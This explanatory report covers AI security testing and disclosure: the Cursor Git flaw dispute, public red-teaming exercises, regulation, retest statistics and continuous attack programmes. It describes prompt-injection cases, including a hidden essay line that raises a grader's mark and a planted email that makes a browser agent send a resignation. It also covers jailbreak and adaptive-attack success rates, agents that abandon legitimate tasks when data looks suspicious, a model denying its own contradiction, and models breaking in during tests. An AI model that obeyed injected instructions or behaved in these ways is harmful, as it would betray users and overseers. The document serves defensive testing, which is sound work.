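Cursor is a program for writing software with AI help, and Mindgard says it has more than seven million active users. When someone opened a project on Windows, Cursor looked for Git, a common tool for tracking changes to code, in several places, including the project folder. If an attacker had put a malicious program there under Git's name, Cursor ran it, and kept running it at intervals, without asking the user or involving the AI model.

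According to Mindgard's *Cursor 0day*, Mindgard reported the flaw to Cursor's published address for security reports on 15 December 2025 and got no confirmation. After Mindgard followed up several times and appealed publicly on LinkedIn, Cursor's head of security replied that an automated process had failed and invited Mindgard to join the private bounty programme on HackerOne.

Mindgard resubmitted the report, and the programme closed it as "informative" and out of scope. When Mindgard objected, HackerOne reopened the report, reproduced the problem and confirmed that Cursor had the details. Mindgard says it then heard nothing more, although it also wrote to Cursor's leadership. Cursor meanwhile released at least 70 new versions (Mindgard's post also gives 197). On 14 July 2026 Mindgard published the flaw, with advice on how users could protect themselves.

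Cursor wrote in *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* (2026) that it generally excludes attacks that depend on malicious material already in a project, because customers choose which projects to open. It considered the risk limited because the attack worked only on Windows and needed a file with one exact name. Customers who handle untrusted projects could turn on Workspace Trust, a setting that opens those projects in a restricted mode. Cursor admitted that it had been too slow to answer Mindgard.

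The argument about responsibility is weak here. Programmers open other people's projects all the time, often to decide whether to trust them, and few would expect that to run a hidden program. The need for an exact file name did not hinder the attacker either, because the attacker chose the name. The public record of the flaw, reproduced in *CVE-2026-63093* (2026) by Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists its severity as high, at 8.7 or 8.8 out of 10 depending on the version of the scale.

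Cursor seems to have fixed a flaw just before Mindgard published it. Ofonagoro (2026), in *Cursor Quietly Patches High-Severity Git Vulnerability*, reports that the company did so without an announcement. A customer on Cursor's forum quoted press reports in which a company spokesperson dated the fix to 13 July, the day before publication. The timing suggests that Cursor acted because publication was coming, but the company hasn't said so.

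The silent repair also caused trouble for the customer, who wrote in *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry* that their security team had stopped staff from using Cursor and could find no official statement that the flaw was gone. The CVE record was little help, since it appeared three days after Mindgard's post and named only version 3.2.16. The catalogue's own copy, MITRE's *CVE-2026-63093* (2026), links to Mindgard's post and another company's notice, but to no notice from Cursor. In August Cursor confirmed on the forum that it had changed how the program finds Git, and told users to install version 3.13.25 or later.

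Mindgard sells AI security testing and benefits from the publicity, but it waited a generous seven months before publishing the flaw, and users had a right to know. Publishing also told attackers about the flaw, and anyone with an older version remained exposed. It would have been even better to give Cursor a firm publication date in the first email, so that it knew how long it had.

A company may fix a flaw even if it closes the report as "informative". Cursor fixed another flaw in three days and then closed that report as informative too, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Pre Trust*. The flaw let a project run commands before the user had chosen to trust it.

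### The American public exercise of 2024

In September and October 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the non-profit Humane Intelligence held an online red-teaming exercise open to any US resident aged 18 or over. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organisers invited lawyers, ethicists and policymakers as well as programmers, and that 457 people enrolled.

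The testers attacked three language models in three settings. They tried to get a meal planner to give harmful advice about food, a travel adviser to make factual errors or propose absurd trips, and a film and television guide to reveal spoilers. These tasks sound trivial, which made them safe to give to strangers. The film guide's job was also much like an AI tutor's, because it had to discuss a story without giving away the ending.

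The organisers chose people from the 30 top scorers for a second exercise, held in person at a security conference from 24 to 26 October. Four owners of AI systems submitted products for testing. Two teams tried to make the products misbehave in six categories of risk. They also assessed whether NIST's own guide to the risks of generative AI was useful to a red team.

Kennedy and colleagues describe the design but don't report the number of failures or name the government partner for the second exercise. Wired reported in August 2025 that the partner was NIST, that the teams had found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave, and that NIST had never published its report. An unnamed source told Wired that the agency had held back several AI documents for fear of clashing with the incoming Trump administration. The four owners could presumably learn from the attacks on their own products,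 but other companies with similar products, and their customers, could not.

A related exercise in Singapore shows that this outcome wasn't inevitable. In late 2024, Humane Intelligence and a Singaporean government agency tested models for cultural bias with participants from nine countries, each working in a different language. Kennedy and colleagues say the results provided data for new benchmarks and revealed problems that the government is now working on. The agency had a use for the findings and was free to act on them.

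### A workshop on classroom chatbots

In summer 2025, Humane Intelligence and Columbia University ran a much smaller exercise at TrustCon, a conference for people who work on online safety. *Red Teaming Generative AI in Classrooms and Beyond* (Weedon, Skeadas and Amos, 2025) calls it a tabletop exercise, although participants attacked real language models. The two scenarios were an educational assistant called "Ask the Historian" and a virtual therapist.

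A participant falsely told the historian model that Sigmund Freud had been afraid of spiders, and the model repeated the claim in later replies. The therapist model sometimes answered factual questions that were usually harmless but dangerous for someone who had just described being depressed. In Spanish, models gave unrequested advice on infidelity that they had avoided giving in English, and one of them then denied having contradicted itself.

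Weedon and colleagues give no numbers and don't name the models, so readers can't tell how common these failures are, and a developer would struggle to reproduce them. But the workshop did yield ideas for tests that a school supplier could easily run, such as repeating every safety question in the languages pupils speak at home. Some of the harms weren't ones that companies normally treat as business risks, so a red team can report them clearly and still find that no department considers them its responsibility.

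### Why nobody may have to act

Public exercises bring in people whom a developer wouldn't think to hire, and they teach participants how AI systems fail. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, draws on 26 interviews and visits to three events and treats both effects as valuable. It also points out an imbalance of power, since the public gets to test finished systems but has no say in those that companies are still developing.

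The participants usually have no contract with the developer, and the organiser can't order it to change anything. At a workshop like the one at TrustCon, the developer may not even know that a test took place. An organiser could fix much of this by accepting only developers who promise to respond in writing to each serious finding by a set date, and by committing to publish the findings whatever happens. This would make the exercise far more useful, though fewer companies would take part.

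### What the law requires in December 2026

The EU's AI Act classifies AI graders as high-risk, along with systems meant to decide admissions, assess what level of education someone should receive, or detect cheating in tests. An AI tutor that assesses pupils and uses the results to steer their learning is probably high-risk too. Providers of these systems will have to manage risks throughout a product's life, keep logs, make human oversight possible and protect the system against manipulation.

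The Digital Omnibus postponed these duties for AI systems used in education from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, so they don't yet bind any supplier of AI that grades schoolwork.

The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. This duty is of limited help to red teams because it applies only when harm has occurred. A team that raises the mark of an invented pupil has harmed nobody, so its finding wouldn't trigger the duty even after 2027.

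The EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. A developer whose model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk must carry out and document adversarial testing, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The developer's own staff may do the testing. These rules apply to the company that develops the model, not to a platform that only uses it, and they don't require the company to reply to uninvited testers.

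Under the Department for Education's product safety standards for generative AI in England, products for schools should filter harmful content, resist jailbreaks and be tested before each new version. The standards also call for a formal complaints procedure through which schools can report safety problems and get them resolved. An outside team could send its report through that procedure, or ask a school to do so, but the standards are guidance and carry no penalties of their own.

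Leaked records are the main exception. Under British data protection law, a school that learns of a breach of pupils' personal data has 72 hours to tell the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. A supplier that holds the data for the school must tell the school without undue delay.

For most other findings, a school's best protection is its contract with the supplier. The contract could require a named contact for outside reports, a reply within five working days, a safe harbour for good-faith testers, and notice to the school of any confirmed finding that affects its pupils. A single primary school has little bargaining power, but a trust that buys for 40 schools could reasonably insist on all four terms.

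## Checking that a fix works and keeps working

Companies that pay for a security test often don't fix the flaws it finds, especially flaws in AI. Cobalt, an American firm that sells penetration tests, publishes figures from its customers each year. Its *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year* reports that 32% of findings about language models were high risk, compared with 12% of findings overall. Customers had fixed only 38% of the high-risk AI findings, the lowest share for any type of application. A year earlier, Cobalt's *Organizations Fix Less Than Half of All Exploitable Vulnerabilities* reported that customers had fixed 21% of flaws in generative AI applications. The rise may be partly due to counting a different set of flaws.

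Elite security teams resolve risks in 10 days while others take 249, according to Cobalt, though it doesn't present these as figures for AI alone. Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026), which draws on more than 16,500 of Cobalt's tests at nearly 3,000 organisations, recommends asking for the half-life of a company's high-risk findings, which is the time it takes to fix half of them. An average repair time would leave out findings that are still open. Cobalt's customers haven't yet fixed half of their high-risk AI findings. In a survey for the same report, 57% of top executives said their organisation consistently met its repair deadlines, but only 15% of security practitioners agreed.

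Cobalt sells tests, so it benefits from alarming figures. Its customers also chose to pay for a test, and companies that never do may well be worse at fixing flaws. Still, a low fix rate for AI is plausible. A programmer can often add a missing access check in a day, but nobody knows how to make a language model ignore every injected instruction.

### What each countermeasure removes

The table ranks countermeasures by how much of the problem they remove, starting with the most complete.

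| Countermeasure | What it removes | How to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Feature switched off | The function, and every attack that needs it | Try all the other ways of reaching the same function |
| Permission withdrawn | Data or actions that a successful attack could reach | Assume the model obeys the attacker, and confirm that the server refuses |
| Code corrected | One software fault | Repeat the forbidden request and a permitted one, then look for the same fault elsewhere |
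| Model retrained | Some of the model's tendency to obey attackers | Make many attempts with new techniques, and test ordinary tasks |
| Filter added | Attacks that resemble those the filter was built for | Test attacks and harmless inputs, with the filter on and off |
| Instructions reworded | Some attacks that worked against the old wording | Make many attempts, and repeat them whenever the model changes |

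When a fix turns off a feature, removes a permission or corrects code, testers can confirm that it worked with a manageable list of requests. Retraining, filters and new instructions only make a bad response less likely, so testers have to estimate how often it still happens.

The most complete way to stop pupils from manipulating a learning platform's essay grader is to switch the grader off, but schools may have bought the platform for that feature. Blocking the grader's access to other pupils' records protects those records but not the mark, because the grader still has to propose one. Removing invisible text from essays doesn't remove instructions written in visible text, so the platform's maker also needs a filter for those or a better model, and preferably a teacher who confirms the mark.

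OpenAI combines several of these countermeasures in its products. When a product has several layers of protection, a team should also test the model with its filter off, because a good filter can hide the model's weaknesses until someone gets past it. Buyers can't easily compare developers' published results. VentureBeat compared four developers' safety documents in 2026 and found that the developers reported different tests.

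### A retest from start to finish

Suppose the maker of the learning platform responds to the sample report about the hidden line by removing invisible text and adding a filter. A thorough retest would go as follows:

1. Reproduce the failure on the old version. If the hidden line no longer works there, something else has changed, and a clean result on the new version proves nothing about the fix.
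2. Run the same essays on the new version and confirm that the failure has gone.
3. Try variants, such as a visible instruction, invented examples of marked answers, or the same line in another language.
4. Tell a skilled attacker exactly how the fix works, and allow time to find a way round it.
5. Check that honest essays still get the marks they got before, including an essay about prompt injection.
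6. Have someone other than the person who made the fix judge the results, using a definition of failure written in advance.

Variants need to differ in technique as well as wording. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, describes an experiment in which two automated tools attacked a small model, producing 7,132 and 4,282 working attacks. Researchers retrained one copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies with three unfamiliar attacks on 40 tasks they had chosen as weak spots. At its worst, the copy trained on the larger collection failed on 19 tasks, compared with 11 for the other copy. With only 40 tasks, that gap could be chance, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups. The researchers think the tools kept reusing a few tricks in different words. A team that retests a grader with 500 rewordings of one hidden line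 could make the same mistake.

For a tutor, the variants should include long conversations. Cisco, which sells security products, found that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded about 2% of the time with a single message and 11% over several turns. For GPT-5.4, the rate rose from about 3% to 25%.

Testing a fix on ordinary use matters because a product can resist attacks by doing less. Zorz notes that agents hardened by standard methods can learn to give up whenever their data looks suspicious, which stops both the attack and the user's task. The researchers avoided this by training their agent to check whether each action served the user's request. It completed 65% of tasks when not under attack, up from 62% before the training.

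Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 shows the tradeoff between blocking attacks and allowing harmless requests. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the safeguards at launch triggered in under 5% of sessions and sometimes caught harmless requests. After the jailbreak that led the US government to restrict the model, Anthropic brought it back with a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). That figure covers only the reported technique, which is only part of a retest. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reported fewer false alarms than at Fable 5's launch, but Anthropic still expected to block some harmless work.

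An independent judge needs access to the finished fix. AISI didn't have that when ChatGPT Agent launched.

### How many clean tries are enough

If an attack works with probability *p* on each independent try, the chance of seeing no success in *n* tries is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual 95% limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If the team retries the hidden line 100 times without success, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the team needs about 3,000 tries without a success. If one of those tries succeeds, the team needs about 4,700 tries in total, with no further successes, to support the same claim.

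Now suppose the attack still works 1% of the time, roughly as it would if a filter stopped 99% of attempts. A team that tries it 100 times has a 37% chance (0.99^100) of seeing no successes and wrongly concluding that the attack no longer works. If 100 pupils each try it once, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets a false mark.

Machine marking makes 3,000 tries practical, but the team has to spread them over many essays. Suppose it submits 30 essays 100 times each. If whether the attack works depends on the essay, the team has effectively tested only 30 cases, and up to about 10% of essays could still be vulnerable.

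A grader's marks also vary by chance, so zero raised marks may be the wrong target. After the fix, the malicious line should raise marks no more often than the harmless line used as a control. The team should decide beforehand how large a remaining difference it would accept, then test enough essays to detect a difference of that size.

Tests on real models confirm that repeated tries matter, though less than the simple formula predicts. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) gives results for a benchmark of indirect injections. Against Claude Opus 5, an attacker succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate rose from 3.1% to 20.0%. It would have reached 38% if every attempt had the same, independent chance of success, so the average evidently combines easy and hard targets, as in CAISI's hijacking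 tests. A team should therefore report results for each target as well as the average.

### Attackers who know the defence

This arithmetic doesn't cover attacks the team hasn't thought of. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, adapting their attacks to each one. Attack success rates had originally been reported as near zero for most of the defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

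The defences included careful instructions, retraining, filters and hidden checks that the attacker supposedly didn't know about. None of them limited which data or tools the model could use. Two defences based on instructions let through as few as 1% of a fixed set of attacks, but over 95% of adaptive ones. PIGuard, the filter that did best in the grading experiments described earlier, failed less often than the other filters but still failed 71% of the time.

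An attack can work better when the attacker knows how the defence works. Against one hidden check, the researchers' automated attack succeeded 76% of the time with no information about the check and 95% of the time with full details. The team shouldn't rely on the fix staying secret, because pupils can learn a lot about a grader by submitting drafts.

More than 500 people also attacked the defences in an online contest. Together they succeeded in every scenario, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected subset. Nasr and colleagues recommend telling human testers about all the defences in a system. They also warn that automatic judges can be wrong or manipulated, and checked their own successful attacks by hand.

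The attackers had large computing budgets, and some could see the filter's confidence score, which a pupil normally couldn't. A school would therefore see a far lower rate of successful attacks than these percentages. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers, but a developer can't call a defence robust just because it stopped earlier attacks.

Better models haven't solved the problem. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to test the automatic mode of Claude Code, its programming agent, in July 2026. The testers used 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen and ran each ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models, according to Anthropic's announcement, which Willison quotes. In August the security researcher Johann Rehberger designed attacks specifically for this product, and they worked in three or four runs out of five, Crosley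 reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*.

Five runs are too few to estimate a rate but enough to prove that the weakness existed. Heaton (2026) argues in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* that both results can be accurate, because the commissioned test measured resistance to attacks written in advance. Running each of that test's 72 scenarios ten times improved the estimate for those scenarios but gave no information about attacks outside them.

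### Continuous testing of the Atlas browser

New attacks keep appearing, so some developers now search for them continuously. ChatGPT Atlas is OpenAI's web browser, and its agent can read pages, click and type on the user's behalf. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model trained to attack this agent. The attacker model writes a prompt injection, and a simulator runs the browser agent on it. The attacker then gets a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, revises the injection and tries again. OpenAI hides this reasoning from outsiders, and it hopes this advantage will help it find attacks before they do.

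In one demonstration, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against such attacks and released it to all Atlas users. It also uses records of the attacks to improve its monitoring and other safeguards, and can add attacks from real adversaries to this process. It still considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The December 2025 announcement doesn't give attack success rates from before and after the update, so readers can't tell how much it helped.

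OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports results for a later, stronger attacker model. On a copy of an earlier Gray Swan contest, the model found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red teamers. In the study by Nasr and colleagues, people had done better than automated attacks. OpenAI then used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6. One class of attack that had worked over 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 worked less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, and Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. OpenAI also tested normal abilities and unnecessary refusals, and found that neither had worsened.

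The 0.05% comes from the same attacker that OpenAI used in training, so it is weak evidence about unfamiliar attacks. In the benchmark that Schneier describes, Sol was barely harder to attack than its predecessor GPT-5.5. Attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against Sol and 20.8% against GPT-5.5. The two tests use different kinds of injection, so both results may be correct. But a customer who saw only OpenAI's figure would expect a much bigger improvement than the benchmark showed.

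### Gray Swan's contests as a standing test

Outside contests can provide attacks that a developer hasn't trained against. Gray Swan's October 2026 contest focused on indirect injections against agents, with new scenarios each week until 2 November. Kahn reports that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the $300,000 in prizes. Contestants attacked agents in isolated environments. A person had to direct every agent, and Gray Swan bars anyone who ignores an agent that misbehaves.

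Attacks from a red-teaming contest remain useful after it ends. According to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, Gray Swan takes attacks for its tests from contests, runs new models on its own benchmarks and publishes every result. It keeps the benchmark questions private so that developers can't train on them. By early December 2026, the tracker had reports on 78 models. For example, single attempts to get help from GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 1.4% of the time for chemical weapons and 2.9% of the time for biological weapons.

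Gray Swan held another contest from 16 to 27 November, in which 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and got models to break their rules 157,308 times, or in 2.8% of messages. Success rates ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. In spring 2025, contestants succeeded in 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts, about 3.4%, according to Gray Swan (2025). The tasks and models differed, so the lower rate isn't evidence of progress. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people now have the skills to attack the leading models, so a low rate may partly reflect weaker attackers.

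Gray Swan has a financial interest in the results, since it sells testing and protection, and the companies whose models it tests are also sponsors and customers. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta helped write the paper by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) on an earlier contest. In July, the non-profit FAR.AI launched a separate public ranking of safeguards, announced in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). A second ranking makes it easier to notice if one tester's results look odd.

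These contests test general models, not a particular school's tutor with its own instructions and access to records. But *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) reports that 15% to 50% of attacks found on one model also work on others. The maker of a tutor should therefore try attacks that have worked on other models, even if it has never seen them used on its own product.

### What to check after release

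A fix can stop working when the supplier changes the model behind the product. In Schneier's figures, the attack success rate within 15 attempts was 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol but 43.9% for Luna, another model in the same family. A supplier that switched from Sol to Luna could double its risk without changing its own code. Default settings can also change. Heaton points out that Claude Code's automatic mode became the default in August, so people who had chosen careful settings months earlier might now be running different ones.

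The supplier should save every successful attack and rerun it after each update, along with new variants. For the learning platform, the tests might look like this:

| Original finding | What to rerun | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Access-control flaw | A permitted and a forbidden request for every action and type of account | Server refuses every forbidden request and allows every permitted one |
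| Hidden line in an essay | Doctored essays, and copies with a harmless line | Marks rise no more often than with the harmless line |
| Answer leakage | Conversations with pupils who are and aren't ready for the solution | Tutor still distinguishes between them |
| Dangerous answer | Old questions, new wordings and harmless questions on the same topic | No dangerous help, and no refusal of honest questions |
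| Biased behaviour plans | About 390 plans per group, to look for a gap of 10 percentage points | Any remaining gap is below the agreed limit |

Between updates, the supplier needs logs of what the product does. A useful log contains the time, account, model version, records opened and outside addresses contacted. If someone reports a flaw in June, the supplier can check whether anyone exploited it in May. Anthropic found the break-ins by its models by reviewing old test transcripts, months after some of the runs.

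Some events are suspicious enough to trigger an alert immediately, such as one account opening 200 records in a minute. The supplier can also create a record for a made-up pupil. Nobody has any reason to open it, so almost any attempt to read it would be worth investigating.

People should also read a sample of conversations, because automatic filters miss things. A purely random sample is an inefficient way to find rare attacks. If 10 of 10,000 chats contain an attack, a reviewer who reads 100 at random has about a 10% chance of seeing at least one. The Rori researchers learned much more from conversations that had scored just below the level that triggered a response. A supplier could read mostly those, plus a smaller random sample in case the filter gives some bad conversations a very low score.

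### Why most alerts may be false

Suppose again that 10 of 10,000 chats contain an attack. A detector that catches 90% of attacks finds nine of them. If it also flags 1% of the 9,990 harmless chats, it produces about 100 false alarms. Only nine of its about 109 alerts, or roughly 8%, point to actual attacks.

In general, if *b* is the share of chats with an attack, *s* the share of attacks that the detector catches and *f* the share of harmless chats that it wrongly flags, then:

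share of correct alerts = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Catching all ten attacks would raise the share of correct alerts to only 9%. Cutting the rate of wrongful flags from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 47%, because the detector would then produce only about ten false alarms. The share also rises when attacks are more common. If 100 of 10,000 chats contained an attack, perhaps in the week before an exam, nearly half of the same detector's alerts would be right, even with the rate of wrongful flags still at 1%.

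A second detector can help by checking what the first one flags. If it were equally accurate and its mistakes were independent of the first's, about eight correct alerts and one false one would remain. In practice, two similar detectors will often flag the same innocent chat, such as one in which a pupil quotes an attack for a computing project.

At two minutes each, reading 109 alerts takes nearly four hours. That is reasonable for a supplier but probably too much for a single teacher, who would soon start ignoring the alerts. As with flagged essays, a person should read the chat before the pupil faces any consequences. But an alert can safely stop the tutor from opening an outside link before anyone reads the chat, since the pupil loses little if the alert is false.

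### Monitoring and pupils' privacy

Logs and human review require the supplier to keep or read what pupils write. Children who come for help with fractions may also tell a tutor about an illness, a parent's divorce or trouble with a teacher. Storing these chats creates its own risk, as the Bondu case showed.

The case for keeping records of the software's actions is much stronger than for keeping whole conversations. A record that an account opened 200 files is useful in an investigation and contains little about any child's life. Since flaws can go unnoticed or unfixed for many months, keeping these records for a year seems reasonable. Conversations could expire after 30 days unless someone is investigating a problem. But an outside address in the action log may itself contain leaked data, so only a few people should be able to read either the log or the conversations.

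If a researcher reports in December that the tutor gave dangerous answers in September, a supplier that has already deleted that month's chats won't be able to find out which pupils received those answers. Keeping every child's chats indefinitely for that purpose would be hard to justify, but schools should know about this limit when they agree on how long to store chats.

Reviewers can work from copies with the names removed, though a pupil who mentions a rare illness and a small village may still be identifiable. Schools also need to tell pupils which people might read their messages, and some will then avoid asking about anything personal. But without any monitoring, a pupil who writes about suicide may go unnoticed. The best compromise is probably to report signs of serious danger to safeguarding staff and keep security reviewers' notes out of ordinary discipline.

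Most retests don't need real conversations. The supplier can rerun old attacks with invented pupils as often as it likes, and read children's messages only to look for problems those tests can't find.
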